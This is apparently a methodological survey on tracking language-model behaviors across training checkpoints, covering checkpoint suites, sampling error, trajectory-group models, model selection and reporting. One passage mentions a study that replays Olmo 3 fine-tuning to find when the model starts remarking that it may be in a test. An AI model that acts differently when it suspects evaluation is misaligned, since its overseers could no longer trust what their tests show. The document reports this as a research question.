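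Large models rarely have several runs because each run is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per hour for each processor, so ten would cost about $27.5 million. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ten times and examined 21 checkpoints, but had not released them.

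### Stage boundaries

A researcher needs the last checkpoint before each new training stage and several from soon after the stage begins, because some behaviors change within a couple of thousand steps of the switch to new data. Closely spaced checkpoints show when a behavior changed but often not why, since developers tend to change several things at once.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the LLM360 project, gives an example. Partway through pretraining the largest, a 375-billion-parameter model, the team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's state, and brought the learning rate (the setting that scales each weight update) back up from near zero over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 just before these changes and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after them, but the data were different, so the two numbers aren't comparable. If a behavior jumped at that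 point, the jump would have at least three possible causes.

Sometimes a training stage starts from a merge of several checkpoints rather than a single checkpoint from the previous stage. Five of the six K2-Horizon models began mid-training from an average of their last four or six pretraining checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in two parallel mid-training runs, then merged the resulting models. The merged model should get its own test, because otherwise an effect of the merging could look like an effect of the next stage's data.

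Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint saved before then may score worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training more than 100 models with complete learning-rate schedules and studying only the final checkpoints. In one comparison, they pretrained separate models on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it takes 630 billion tokens of training instead of the 320 billion needed for a single run. The six checkpoints also come from different runs, so they don't form a trajectory in the usual sense.

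*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and never lowers the learning rate after the initial warm-up, so its checkpoints differ only in how much data the model has seen. This probably makes the final models somewhat weaker, as the team acknowledges, but it seems the better compromise for studying trajectories.

### Prompts and repeated measurement

If a model gets a fraction p of n independent prompts right, the standard error of its score is

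√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 240 prompts and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 6.3 points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. A sudden jump from 10% to 90% would be obvious with far fewer prompts, but a five-point decline after fine-tuning could easily be chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps because an unusually hard set then lowers all the scores, which distorts the comparison less.

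The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. Wen and colleagues wrote 200 versions of each of three puzzles, which makes 600 prompts but only three kinds of trick. In their test on historical figures, they sampled 200 answers to each of five questions per figure. Those thousand answers give a precise score for the five questions, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the model can identify people from scattered facts in general.

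A model's score depends partly on the wording of the prompts and the choice of examples, and a group model has to separate this noise from the effects of training. Testing the same checkpoint several times with different wordings or examples measures the noise directly. Repeating identical prompts doesn't help if the model always gives its most probable answer, because the answers will be the same. Four repetitions with fresh examples, as Wen and colleagues used, halve the error from the choice of examples but don't reduce the error from having too few questions.

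A researcher who can't repeat every test could repeat tests at a few checkpoints, including at least one where the score is changing fast. Noise may well be larger there than on a plateau, in which case a single noise estimate from a plateau would make the rest of the curve look more certain than it is.

### Data order and optimizer state

Even a perfectly measured trajectory may not show what caused it. If the developers saved the data order, a researcher can look up what the model was trained on between a good checkpoint and a bad one. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included tools for this, along with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps.

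Researchers need the optimizer's state to resume a run without disturbing training, because common optimizers keep running averages of recent updates for every weight. With the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data, they can resume training from the checkpoint before a collapse and save much more often. They can also change the data and see whether the collapse still happens.

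An accident in the largest K2-Horizon run gives some idea of how faithfully a resumed run would repeat the original. The loss spiked near step 199,540, and the team restarted the run repeatedly from a checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next four steps. The run passed that point cleanly only when the team went back to step 196,000. Loss spikes are not behaviors, but this suggests that a replay can reproduce a very local event, though not every time.

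Training logs matter because released checkpoints leave out any stretch of training that the team abandoned before restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model went through 43 such rollbacks, one of which undid 22,124 steps, so its published checkpoints probably make the training look more stable than it was.

Outsiders who have the data order can also produce checkpoints that a release lacks. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the group cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning with the original data order and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, to see when the model starts to mention that it might be in a test.

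### What is public

*Pythia* (2023) is the oldest suite still in wide use, and its models were all trained on the same data in the same order. Among newer releases, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a separate model for each stage of post-training. The table compares the main suites on the requirements where they differ most.

| Suite | Parameters | Runs per size | Pretraining checkpoints | Later stages | Described by |
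| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 per run, about 2B tokens apart after step 1,000 | None | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | 1 | Hundreds | All stages, with gaps | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | 1 | More than 40 | One model per stage in version 1.5 | Wen and colleagues; *Apertus 1.5* |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B to 375B | 1 | At most 70 per model, counting all stages | All stages | *K2-Horizon* |
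| EvoLM | Mainly 1B and 4B | 1 per recipe | Final models only | Final models only | Qi and colleagues |
| SwaFlow | 150M to 3B | 1, plus short branches | Every 40B tokens up to 2T | Brief mid-training | Oba and colleagues |

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is another option. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists 118 checkpoints, about 94 billion tokens apart, from the model's three pretraining stages. At that spacing, the chance of catching an episode as short as OLMo3-32B's collapse is at most 42%. There are also ten checkpoints, spaced much more closely, from the stages that taught the model to handle long inputs, and one from each step of post-training.

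PolyPythias is clearly the best suite for checkpoint spacing and number of runs, but its models can do very little. Models of every size scored near chance on four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues left Pythia models below 410 million parameters out of their study of learning order for the same reason. These models also can't be used to study sycophancy in an assistant, because none of them went through post-training. The original Pythia suite goes up to 12 billion parameters, but its larger sizes have only one run each.

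Olmo 3 is the best choice for behaviors that need a capable model. It has checkpoints from every stage of training, and Wen and colleagues were also able to load its optimizer state. Some checkpoints are missing, however. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* has only its last few post-training checkpoints because of a problem with saving the earlier ones.

K2-Horizon's checkpoints cover many stages of training but are sparse within each stage. Four of its models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens each, so even if all 70 checkpoints of one model came from pretraining, the average gap between them would be more than 300 billion tokens. An unusual strength is that the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on identical batches of text at every step, as were the two models in another pair. If a behavior dipped at the same step in both models of a pair, the text would be the first cause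 to suspect.

SwaFlow comes closest to meeting the requirements on data order and optimizer state, with 386 full training states. But most of its models recover text from noise instead of predicting the next token, and they scored at chance on multiple-choice questions until a late extra stage of training. The suite also includes conventional models of three sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, which are more useful here. For stage boundaries alone, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) is worth considering because its release includes checkpoints from six stages between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

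Researchers can partly make up for the lack of repeated runs by combining suites, as Huang and Cai did in their sycophancy study. But unlike runs that differ only in seed, different lineages vary in data, size and recipe all at once, so any of these differences may explain why two trajectories diverge.

### Closed laboratories

Closed laboratories disclose little about their checkpoints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the intermediate checkpoints of their leading models, and there seems to be no public program that gives outside researchers a model's full checkpoint lineage.

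Laboratories must save many checkpoints, if only to recover from hardware failures. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a computing cluster at the Chinese company DeepSeek, where a system saves the weights and the optimizer's state about every five minutes. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Keeping every pretraining checkpoint of their largest model, whose final weights take up 758 gigabytes, would have required about 1.4 petabytes for the weights alone. A laboratory that wants dense trajectories probably has to decide before the run starts to keep more checkpoints, or else test each one before deleting it.

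### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants to track 20 behaviors in ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, testing 60 checkpoints of each run with 240 prompts per behavior. That is 200 trajectories and 12,000 scores, and it requires

20 × 10 × 60 × 240 = 2,880,000 answers.

For a model this small, that is practical, especially if the test compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the model write its own. Repeating every test with four sets of examples would bring the total to 11.5 million. Spread evenly over Pythia's 300 billion tokens of training, the 60 checkpoints would be 5 billion tokens apart. Over OLMo3-32B's 5.5 trillion tokens, they would be 92 billion apart and would more likely than not miss the arithmetic collapse.

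The standard error of each score near 50% is the 3.2 points worked out above, which is good enough for large changes. The number of independent runs is a more serious limit. Two hundred trajectories sound like a respectable sample, but they come from only ten runs, and trajectories from the same run are not independent. For estimating an average, survey statisticians correct for this kind of bundling with

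effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each bundle and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same bundle. With n = 200, m = 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 trajectories are worth about 30 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth ten.

A similar problem arises because each behavior appears ten times, once in each run. A trajectory group with 30 members could contain just three behaviors. It would be good evidence that those three develop reliably in the same way, but weak evidence for a general kind of development that other behaviors also follow.

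More prompts would fix neither problem. Going from 240 to 960 would cut the standard error to 1.6 points but still leave ten runs and 20 behaviors. It would be better to use 60 prompts in each of 40 runs. This would produce the same number of answers as 240 prompts in ten runs and raise the standard error on each score to about 6.5 points, but it would provide four times as many independent histories. The obstacle is the need to train 30 more runs.

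## Fitting a trajectory-group model, step by step

A researcher can fit a group-based trajectory model (GBTM) to a table of scores with one row per case and one column per checkpoint. In this model, each row follows one of a few typical curves, plus noise. The researcher estimates the curves and how common each one is, then calculates the probability that each row came from each curve.

### The model

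Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, fitted a GBTM to the arrest records of 1,057 people from Chicago. With checkpoints in place of ages, their formula for one case i is

P(Yᵢ) = Σⱼ πⱼ Πₜ p(yᵢₜ | t, βⱼ).

Yᵢ is the case's whole trajectory, and yᵢₜ is its score at checkpoint t. The groups run from j = 1 to J, and πⱼ is the share of cases in group j, so the shares add up to 1. The coefficients βⱼ determine the shape of the group's curve, and p is the probability of a score for a case that follows that curve. The product Π runs over checkpoints. The sum Σ runs over groups because the case's group is unknown.

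The log-likelihood of the whole table is log L = Σᵢ log P(Yᵢ), and the best-fitting model uses the shares and curves that maximize it.

The form of p depends on the score. For a question that a model passes or fails, p is the height of the curve if the model passes and one minus that height if it fails. Nagin describes a study of this kind, in which Montreal boys reported each year from age 11 to 17 whether they had been in a delinquent gang. About 74% of the boys had a probability of gang membership near zero throughout. Of the two other groups, each about 13% of the boys, one started with a high probability at 11, while the other started near zero and later overtook it.

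Multiplying over checkpoints assumes independence within a group. Once we know a case's group, knowing its score at one checkpoint should not help us predict its score at another. *Using the Beta distribution in group-based trajectory models* (Elmer, Jones and Nagin, 2018) points out that scores in the table as a whole will still be correlated, because a case with high early scores probably belongs to a group with high late ones. The model assumes that group membership accounts for all of that correlation, which is a strong assumption for neighboring checkpoints because they have similar weights and are usually tested on the same prompts.

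### A posterior worked by hand

Suppose that the cases are test questions, that there are four checkpoints, and that we already know the curves of two groups.

| Group | Share | Pass at 1 | Pass at 2 | Pass at 3 | Pass at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .4 | .1 | .2 | .8 | .9 |
| B | .6 | .2 | .4 | .5 | .6 |

Questions in group A go from mostly wrong to mostly right after the second checkpoint, while those in group B improve slowly. On one question, the record is fail, fail, pass, pass. Its probability is

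under A: .9 × .8 × .8 × .9 = .5184

under B: .8 × .6 × .5 × .6 = .1440.

Multiplying by the shares gives .4 × .5184 = .2074 for A and .6 × .1440 = .0864 for B. These products add up to .2938, which is P(Yᵢ) in the formula. The posterior probability of A, meaning its probability given the record, is .2074 / .2938, or about .71.

The record is 3.6 times as likely under A as under B, but A is the smaller group, so the posterior odds for A are only 2.4 to 1. Software such as *trajmsm* (2024) assigns each case to the group with the highest posterior probability, so it would put this question in A. If the model had also passed the question at the second checkpoint, the posterior probability of A would have been .47, and the question would have gone to B.

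The same arithmetic shows why independence matters. If the researcher tests four more checkpoints, each right next to one of the originals, and gets the same answers, the posterior for A rises from .71 to .90. This happens because the formula treats the new results as independent evidence, even though the extra tests may have added almost no information.

### Estimating the curves and shares

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the curves and shares too. A common method is expectation-maximization (EM), which works as follows:

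1. Start from random guesses for the shares and curves.
2. Calculate every case's posterior for every group, as above. This is the expectation step.
3. Set each group's share to its average posterior. Refit its curve to all the cases, weighting each case by its posterior for that group. This is the maximization step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

The question above counts as .71 of a case in group A and .29 of a case in group B. If the only other question were the one with the extra pass, A's share would rise from .4 to .59 after one round. A's pass probability at the second checkpoint would also rise, from .2 to .40, provided its curve can take any shape.

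No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, where small changes don't improve the fit even though a very different set of curves would. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starts and keep the best result. *The GRoLTS-Checklist* (van de Schoot, Sijbrandij and colleagues, 2017), a set of reporting guidelines for trajectory studies, cites a recommendation of at least 50 to 100 sets of starting values. It is reassuring if several starts reach the same best solution.

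Mixtures of logistic regressions suit pass-or-fail scores, and *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) describes free software that fits them with EM. The program that Elmer and colleagues used instead maximizes the likelihood with a quasi-Newton method, and this method can also stop at a local maximum.

### Allowing variation within a group

Suppose that several behaviors jump when mid-training begins, some to 60% and others to 80%. A GBTM has to treat the difference as noise or split the behaviors into two groups. A growth mixture model (GMM) can keep them together, because it lets each case depart from its group's curve. Den Teuling, Pauws and van den Heuvel (2024), in *latrend*, a software package for comparing clustering methods, set out the two models side by side for numerical scores. The versions for probabilities are

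GBTM: logit pᵢₜ = fⱼ(t)

GMM: logit pᵢₜ = fⱼ(t) + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢt.

The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The group's curve is fⱼ. The random effects u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ raise or lower the curve for case i and make it steeper or flatter. The model assumes that they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix Σⱼ. Since nobody observes them, the likelihood averages over their possible values:

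P(Yᵢ) = Σⱼ πⱼ ∫ Πₜ p(yᵢₜ | t, βⱼ, u) φ(u; 0, Σⱼ) du,

where φ is the normal density.

This flexibility makes the results depend on what the researcher assumes about the variances. Lennon, Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Framework to construct and interpret latent class trajectory modelling*, fitted five groups to the body mass index of 177,455 men at four ages, under seven assumptions about variation within and between groups. In the six models that converged, the largest group contained between 41% and 68% of the men. The group assignments from the two models they favored most matched only moderately, with a kappa of .57.

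Software defaults can make this worse. *Variance constraints strongly influenced model performance in growth mixture modeling* found in simulations that the default model, which forces the variances to be equal across groups, consistently performed very poorly. With 100 cases, every version of the model had problems. The 200 trajectories in the worked budget above might be equivalent to only about 30 independent ones, so a GMM with separate variances for each group is probably too complex for that data.

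Researchers also disagree about what the groups mean. Chen, Curhan and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Group-Based Trajectory Modeling for Paired Repeated Measures*, argue that a GMM assumes literal subpopulations, while a GBTM suits approximating a continuous range of trajectories with a few typical ones. Elmer and colleagues likewise say that most populations do not literally consist of groups. On this reading, the groups are more like the bars of a histogram. Such groups are enough to summarize how behaviors develop, but to claim that behaviors develop in distinct ways, a researcher needs groups that remain when the model allows variation within them.

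Another useful rival is a model with no groups at all. Elhakeem, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Using linear and natural cubic splines, SITAR, and latent trajectory models*, describe SITAR, which fits one shared curve h and shifts or stretches it for each case:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + h((t − bᵢ)exp(cᵢ)) + noise.

Here aᵢ moves the curve up or down, bᵢ moves it earlier or later, and cᵢ makes it faster or slower. They used the model for bone growth, where girls and boys follow a similar curve but girls reach peak growth at 12.2 years and boys at 13.9. The model also suits skills that all follow one S-shaped curve, with harder skills appearing later. If it predicts checkpoint scores as well as a three-group model does, there is little reason to speak of three kinds of development. Elhakeem and colleagues warn that it may not suit curves with several peaks and troughs, so oscillating behaviors would need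 a different model.

### Clustering by distance

A simpler approach is to measure how far apart the curves are and group the nearby ones. In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the program picks that many trajectories at random as centers. It assigns every trajectory to the nearest center, replaces each center with the average of its members, and repeats until the centers settle. The usual distance between trajectories a and b is

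d(a, b) = √Σₜ(aₜ − bₜ)².

K-means is fast and makes no assumption about the shape of the curves, so it is good for a first look. But it requires all trajectories to have scores at the same points, and it gives no membership probabilities. It also gives a score from ten prompts the same weight as one from a thousand.

The choice of distance affects which curves count as similar. Dynamic time warping, one of the options that *Deep clustering of longitudinal data* (2018) lists for k-means, stretches parts of the time axis to line up two curves before comparing them. The ordinary distance between the scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is 1, but their warped distance is zero because they make the same jump at different times. This helps with grouping behaviors by whether they rise abruptly, but not by when they rise. *How can methods for classifying and clustering trajectories be used* (2025) uses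 a related measure, a generalized Fréchet distance, for cognitive decline. It works even when people have different numbers of measurements at different times, so it would also help with runs whose checkpoints don't match.

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of trajectories, where each has many close neighbors. It gradually increases the distance at which trajectories count as neighbors, links them into clusters, and keeps the clusters that persist longest. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters, and isolated trajectories stay unassigned. Leaving them unassigned seems right for training, where a strange curve may be the only one of its kind.

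Another option is to summarize each curve by a few features, such as its onset, steepest rise, final level and largest fall, and cluster the curves by those features. Den Teuling and colleagues note that this needs more measurements per case than a mixture model does, because it estimates each trajectory's features separately. Checkpoint studies have an advantage here. PolyPythias has 154 checkpoints per run, while Lennon and colleagues had four measurements per person.

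The adjusted Rand index measures how much two methods agree on which cases belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. High agreement suggests that the groups are distinct, but the methods may also agree because they divide a continuous spread at the same place.

### Grouping moments instead of curves

Hidden Markov models, which researchers have already applied to training runs, answer a different question. They assume that a run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint and can move between them. The probability of a record is a sum over all the paths s₁, …, s_T that the run could have taken through the states:

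P(Yᵢ) = Σ Πₜ a(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) p(yᵢₜ | sₜ).

Here a is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and a(s₀, s₁) is the probability of starting in s₁. In a GBTM, a case has one group for its whole trajectory, whereas in a hidden Markov model its state can change at every checkpoint, so the hidden Markov model groups moments of training. A researcher might find a state in which the training data are memorized but test scores are low, then ask how long different runs stay in it. This would help identify phases of training, but it would not by itself sort behaviors by how they develop.

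### Choices for checkpoint data

**Scores.** If a checkpoint answers k of n prompts correctly, p can be a binomial distribution, which treats the answers as independent and equally likely to be correct. But prompts are rarely independent, and behaviors in a group will not follow its curve exactly. Scores then vary around the curve more than a binomial model allows, and fitting the model will tend to add groups to account for the extra variation.

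The beta-binomial distribution lets the underlying probability vary around the curve. It multiplies the variance of the count by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers. The same formula corrects for trajectories bundled in runs, though n and ρ have different meanings there. Even a ρ of .02 raises the standard error of a 50% score on 240 prompts from 3.2 to about 7.8 points. The beta-binomial is probably the best default for accuracy scores, because it allows for extra noise and still uses the number of prompts.

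A beta distribution can model continuous scores between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a correct answer. Elmer and colleagues used one to model how much of the brain activity of 396 comatose patients fell below a threshold. Their scores piled up near 0 and 1, a pattern that a bell curve cannot reproduce. Scores for abilities that a model either has or lacks may also pile up there. A beta distribution doesn't allow exact zeros and ones, so Elmer and colleagues moved those scores inward by about .001. The binomial and beta-binomial distributions don't need that adjustment.

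**Time.** Models change fastest early in training, so it often makes sense to plot scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens. This affects which shapes a smooth curve can follow, but every checkpoint still counts equally in the likelihood. A log scale also compresses the later stages. On an axis from 2 billion to 5.5 trillion tokens, the second half of pretraining takes up only 9% of the length, and mid-training on another 100 billion tokens would add about 0.2%. A lineage that includes post-training therefore needs a separate time scale and curve segment for each stage.

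**Curves.** Most studies of people use polynomials, but these can bend where the data don't. When Neil and colleagues used cubic curves, arrests in two of their three groups appeared to rise at age 30. The data contained no such rise, and it disappeared when they used splines, which join short polynomial pieces at points called knots. Elhakeem and colleagues say that three to five knots are enough for some patterns, though long series may need more. A logistic curve's floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness are easy to interpret, but the curve can't rise and then fall. Smooth polynomials and splines with few knots tend to spread a sudden jump over several checkpoints.

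**Autocorrelated errors.** If a behavior scores above its group's curve at one checkpoint, it will probably do so at the next. Elhakeem and colleagues assumed no such correlation because their bone scans were far enough apart. For checkpoints a few billion tokens apart, the model needs an error correlation that fades as the distance in tokens grows. If the software doesn't support this, the researcher can refit the model to every third or fourth checkpoint and see whether the groups change, though this check could miss short episodes.

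**Runs.** Behaviors in the same run also share errors. Chen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in hearing data, where a woman's two ears are related. They had tests at seven sound frequencies for both ears of 3,136 women, and treated each ear's hearing across the frequencies as a trajectory. Their model allows a woman's two ears to belong to different groups while sharing some of their noise and some of what determines their group. In simulations, it corrected the biases caused by treating the ears as unrelated.

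The same design would not scale to a whole run. With three groups, two ears can have nine combinations of groups, but 20 behaviors can have about 3.5 billion. A more practical model adds a term for whatever affects the entire run at one checkpoint:

logit pᵢₜ = fⱼ(t) + c_rₜ,

where c_rₜ is the shift shared by all behaviors in run r at checkpoint t. A second term can account for the same behavior appearing in several runs. Shared shifts won't absorb everything, though. In the Olmo 3 models, different tests collapsed at different checkpoints.

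**Several behaviors together.** If the question is whether sycophancy and refusal develop together, the case becomes a run or a lineage, and the model needs both trajectories. Nagin describes a joint model, which can be written as

P(Yᵢ, Zᵢ) = Σⱼ Σₖ πⱼₖ P(Yᵢ | j) P(Zᵢ | k).

Y and Z are the two trajectories, and πⱼₖ is the share of cases in group j for the first behavior and group k for the second. The model estimates both sets of curves, the size of each group, and how group membership for one behavior relates to group membership for the other. It could show, for example, whether models whose sycophancy jumps in mid-training also tend to refuse less later.

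A multi-trajectory model instead gives each group one curve for every behavior. *Multi-Trajectories of Conduct Problems, Hyperactivity/Inattention, and Peer Problems Across Childhood* used this method to sort Scottish children into six groups, each with three curves. Both models need many independent lineages. With three groups for each of two behaviors, the joint model has eight free shares to estimate as well as the curves, so ten runs are too few.

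### How many groups

Researchers usually fit one group, then two, then three, and compare the results. The most common guide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters:

BIC = −2 log L + q log n,

where q is the number of parameters and n is the number of cases. Lower is better in this form, but some trajectory software reverses the sign, so that higher is better. With cubic curves and pass-or-fail scores, each new group adds four curve coefficients and one share. For 200 cases, the penalty is 5 × log 200 = 26.5, so the new group has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 13.2.

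Dependence between cases makes this too easy, so the model has to represent the dependence directly. Using a smaller n isn't enough. With an effective sample size of 30, the penalty would fall to 17, but the log-likelihood would still treat all 200 trajectories as independent.

BIC can also keep improving as groups are added. Nine of the 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that van de Schoot and colleagues examined reported this for BIC or a similar criterion. Researchers then use judgment to choose the number of groups. Neil and colleagues, for example, found that models with three and four groups both fit well, and chose three because the fourth group only split the high-arrest group without adding insight.

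An implausible BIC can show that the search for the best fit failed. For the men in Lennon and colleagues' study, BIC was 3,324,009 with two groups, 3,310,908 with three, 3,324,128 with four and 3,301,301 with five. A four-group model can always match the fit of a three-group model by leaving one group empty, so its BIC should have been at most about 60 points worse, the penalty for five extra parameters. It was over 13,000 points worse, and the model put all the men in one group. The search had evidently stopped at a poor solution, so it makes sense to try more random starts before trusting any of the comparisons.

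The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test compares two models that differ by one group. To test three groups against two, a researcher fits both models and records how much the third group improves the log-likelihood. They then simulate several hundred datasets from the two-group model and fit both models to each one. If few simulated datasets show an improvement as large as the one in the real data, the third group has some support. Van de Schoot and colleagues report that the test works well in simulations but that in real data it often favors every added group. For data from training runs, the simulated datasets should include the shifts that trajectories in the same run share. Otherwise, the test may favor an extra group that only reflects those shifts.

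Other measures describe how clearly the cases fall into groups. Relative entropy is

E = 1 − [−Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ] / (n log J),

where pᵢⱼ is case i's posterior for group j. It is 1 if every assignment is certain and 0 if every group is equally probable for every case. The average posterior is simpler. It takes the cases assigned to a group and averages their posteriors for that group, and the usual minimum is .7. Neil and colleagues' three groups had averages of .98, .88 and .94.

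These measures can conflict. If every case in group A were like the fail, fail, pass, pass question, the average posterior would be .71, which just passes. But relative entropy for such cases would be .13, well below the minimum of .5 that Lennon and colleagues suggest. Their other measure, the odds of correct classification, divides the odds of membership after seeing the record by the odds before. It should exceed 5 but would be 3.6 here, so it would also fail.

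With checkpoint data, the opposite problem is more likely, because each behavior has so many answers. Suppose two equally large groups have flat curves at 50% and 55%, and each behavior has 240 answers at each of 60 checkpoints. If a behavior averages 53%, a binomial model would assign it to the upper group with odds of more than a million to one. Entropy would be close to 1 even if the behaviors were spread evenly from 45% to 60%. High entropy is therefore weak evidence that the groups are real, and van de Schoot and colleagues advise against using it to choose the number of groups.

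Researchers also set a minimum group size. Elhakeem and colleagues required 5% of cases, while Lennon and colleagues aimed for 1%. But with 20 behaviors in ten runs, a group with 5% of the trajectories could contain only one behavior, so requiring a minimum number of different behaviors and runs would be more informative.

Marcoulides and Trinchera (2021) write in *Residual-Based Algorithm for Growth Mixture Modeling* that no criterion for choosing the number of groups is generally accepted. They tested an automatic alternative that repeatedly moves cases to the group whose curve leaves the smallest errors. It found the right number of groups in 60% to 85% of simulated datasets with 180 cases, and in at least 90% with 540 or more. But every dataset contained two, three or four real groups, so the experiment can't show whether the method would find groups where none exist. Simulations of BIC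 suggest that this is a serious risk.

### What a study should report

Because so many choices affect the groups, van de Schoot and colleagues developed the Guidelines for Reporting on Latent Trajectory Studies (GRoLTS) with a panel of experts. The checklist has 16 items, some with several parts, for a maximum score of 21. The table shows how many of the 38 post-traumatic stress studies reported each item and what that item would mean for checkpoints.

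| GRoLTS item | Studies reporting it | In a checkpoint study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unit of time | 74% | Steps, tokens or log tokens |
| 2. Variation in timing within a wave | 8% | Whether checkpoints match across runs |
| 3. Missing data: cause, related variables, treatment | 5%, 61%, about 90% | Deleted checkpoints, rollbacks, failed tests |
| 4. Distribution of the scores | 18% | Scores at 0, at 1 and in between |
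| 5. Software | 95% | Program, version and default settings |
| 6. Alternative variance assumptions: within groups, between groups | 29%, 0% | GBTM against GMM, equal against separate variances |
| 7. Alternative curve shapes | 42% | Polynomial, spline, logistic |
| 8. Use of explanatory variables | 86% | Model size, data mixture, training stage |
| 9. Number of random starts | 3% | The same, and how often the best solution recurred |
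| 10. Selection criteria | 97% | BIC with its sign, and any tests |
| 11. All models fitted, including one group | 63% | Also a shared-curve model such as SITAR |
| 12. Group sizes in every model | 16% | Trajectories, behaviors and runs per group |
| 13. Entropy | About 95% | Entropy, with the number of prompts |
| 14. Plots: final curves, curves of every model, individual trajectories | 100%, 0%, 13% | Individual curves colored by run |
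| 15. Numerical results | 63% | Coefficients and their uncertainty |
| 16. Code | 5% | Code, prompts and scores |

The average score was 9.47 out of 21, and the best study scored 15. All 38 studies plotted their final curves, but only five showed the individual trajectories behind them. A plot of the individual trajectories is probably the most useful one for a reader, because it shows whether any real case looks like the group's curve. Some gaps have persisted. *Group-based trajectory modeling for supportive care needs in Chinese cancer survivors*, a later review using the same checklist, found no study that reported why data were missing.

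## Sudden jumps and delayed generalization

Some abilities appear between one checkpoint and the next. Averaging over runs can make such a jump look gradual, as can the curves that trajectory studies usually fit. Conversely, an ability that seems to appear suddenly on a test may have been developing inside the model for most of training.

### Curves for a jump

Suppose a behavior scores 0 at the first five of ten checkpoints and 1 at the last five. The second row of the table gives the least-squares cubic fit to these scores.

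| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic | .06 | −.11 | −.08 | .09 | .35 | .65 | .91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | .94 |

The cubic fit rises over seven intervals, although the score changes in only one. The fit also falls at the end, so a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model had begun to lose the ability.

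Even a straight line on the logit scale can produce a sharp jump from 0% to 100%, but many scores don't start at 0% or end at 100%. For a jump from 25% to 70%, a least-squares cubic on the logit scale still peaks at 74% and ends at 67%.

A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling avoids these false bends:

y(t) = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−k(t − τ))).

Here f is the floor, c is the ceiling and k is the steepness. The onset τ is the time when the score passes halfway between floor and ceiling. The middle 80% of the rise takes 4.4/k.

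A change-point model is even simpler, with a score of f before τ and c from τ onward. To fit it, a researcher tries every gap between neighboring checkpoints, averages the scores on each side, and keeps the gap with the smallest squared error. Another version changes the slope instead of the level, which suits benchmarks that stay at chance and then climb steadily. A behavior that appears, disappears and returns needs three change points.

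### Onset between two checkpoints

Suppose a behavior's score in a Pythia run is at its floor at step 20,000 and at its ceiling at step 21,000. The onset lies within those 1,000 steps. If every point in the interval is equally likely, the midpoint is the best estimate, with a standard error of 1,000/√12, or about 290 steps.

The two scores give only a lower limit on the steepness, k. A rise that took 500 steps and one that took five could produce the same scores, so the likelihood levels off as k increases. The fitted k will then be very large and depend mostly on when the software stopped searching.

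Statisticians call an onset like this interval-censored. Let G(t) be the share of cases whose onset comes by time t. In the standard likelihood, a case with an onset between checkpoints a and b contributes G(b) − G(a), and a case that still lacks the ability at the last checkpoint, T, contributes 1 − G(T). Runs with no observed onset therefore stay in the analysis. Dropping them would make the ability look more reliable than it is, and recording T as their onset would create a false "late" group.

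### Why averages look gradual

Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at checkpoint 1, the second at checkpoint 2, and so on. By checkpoint t, t of the runs have jumped, so the mean score is t/10. The mean rises in a straight line, although no run ever scores between 0 and 1.

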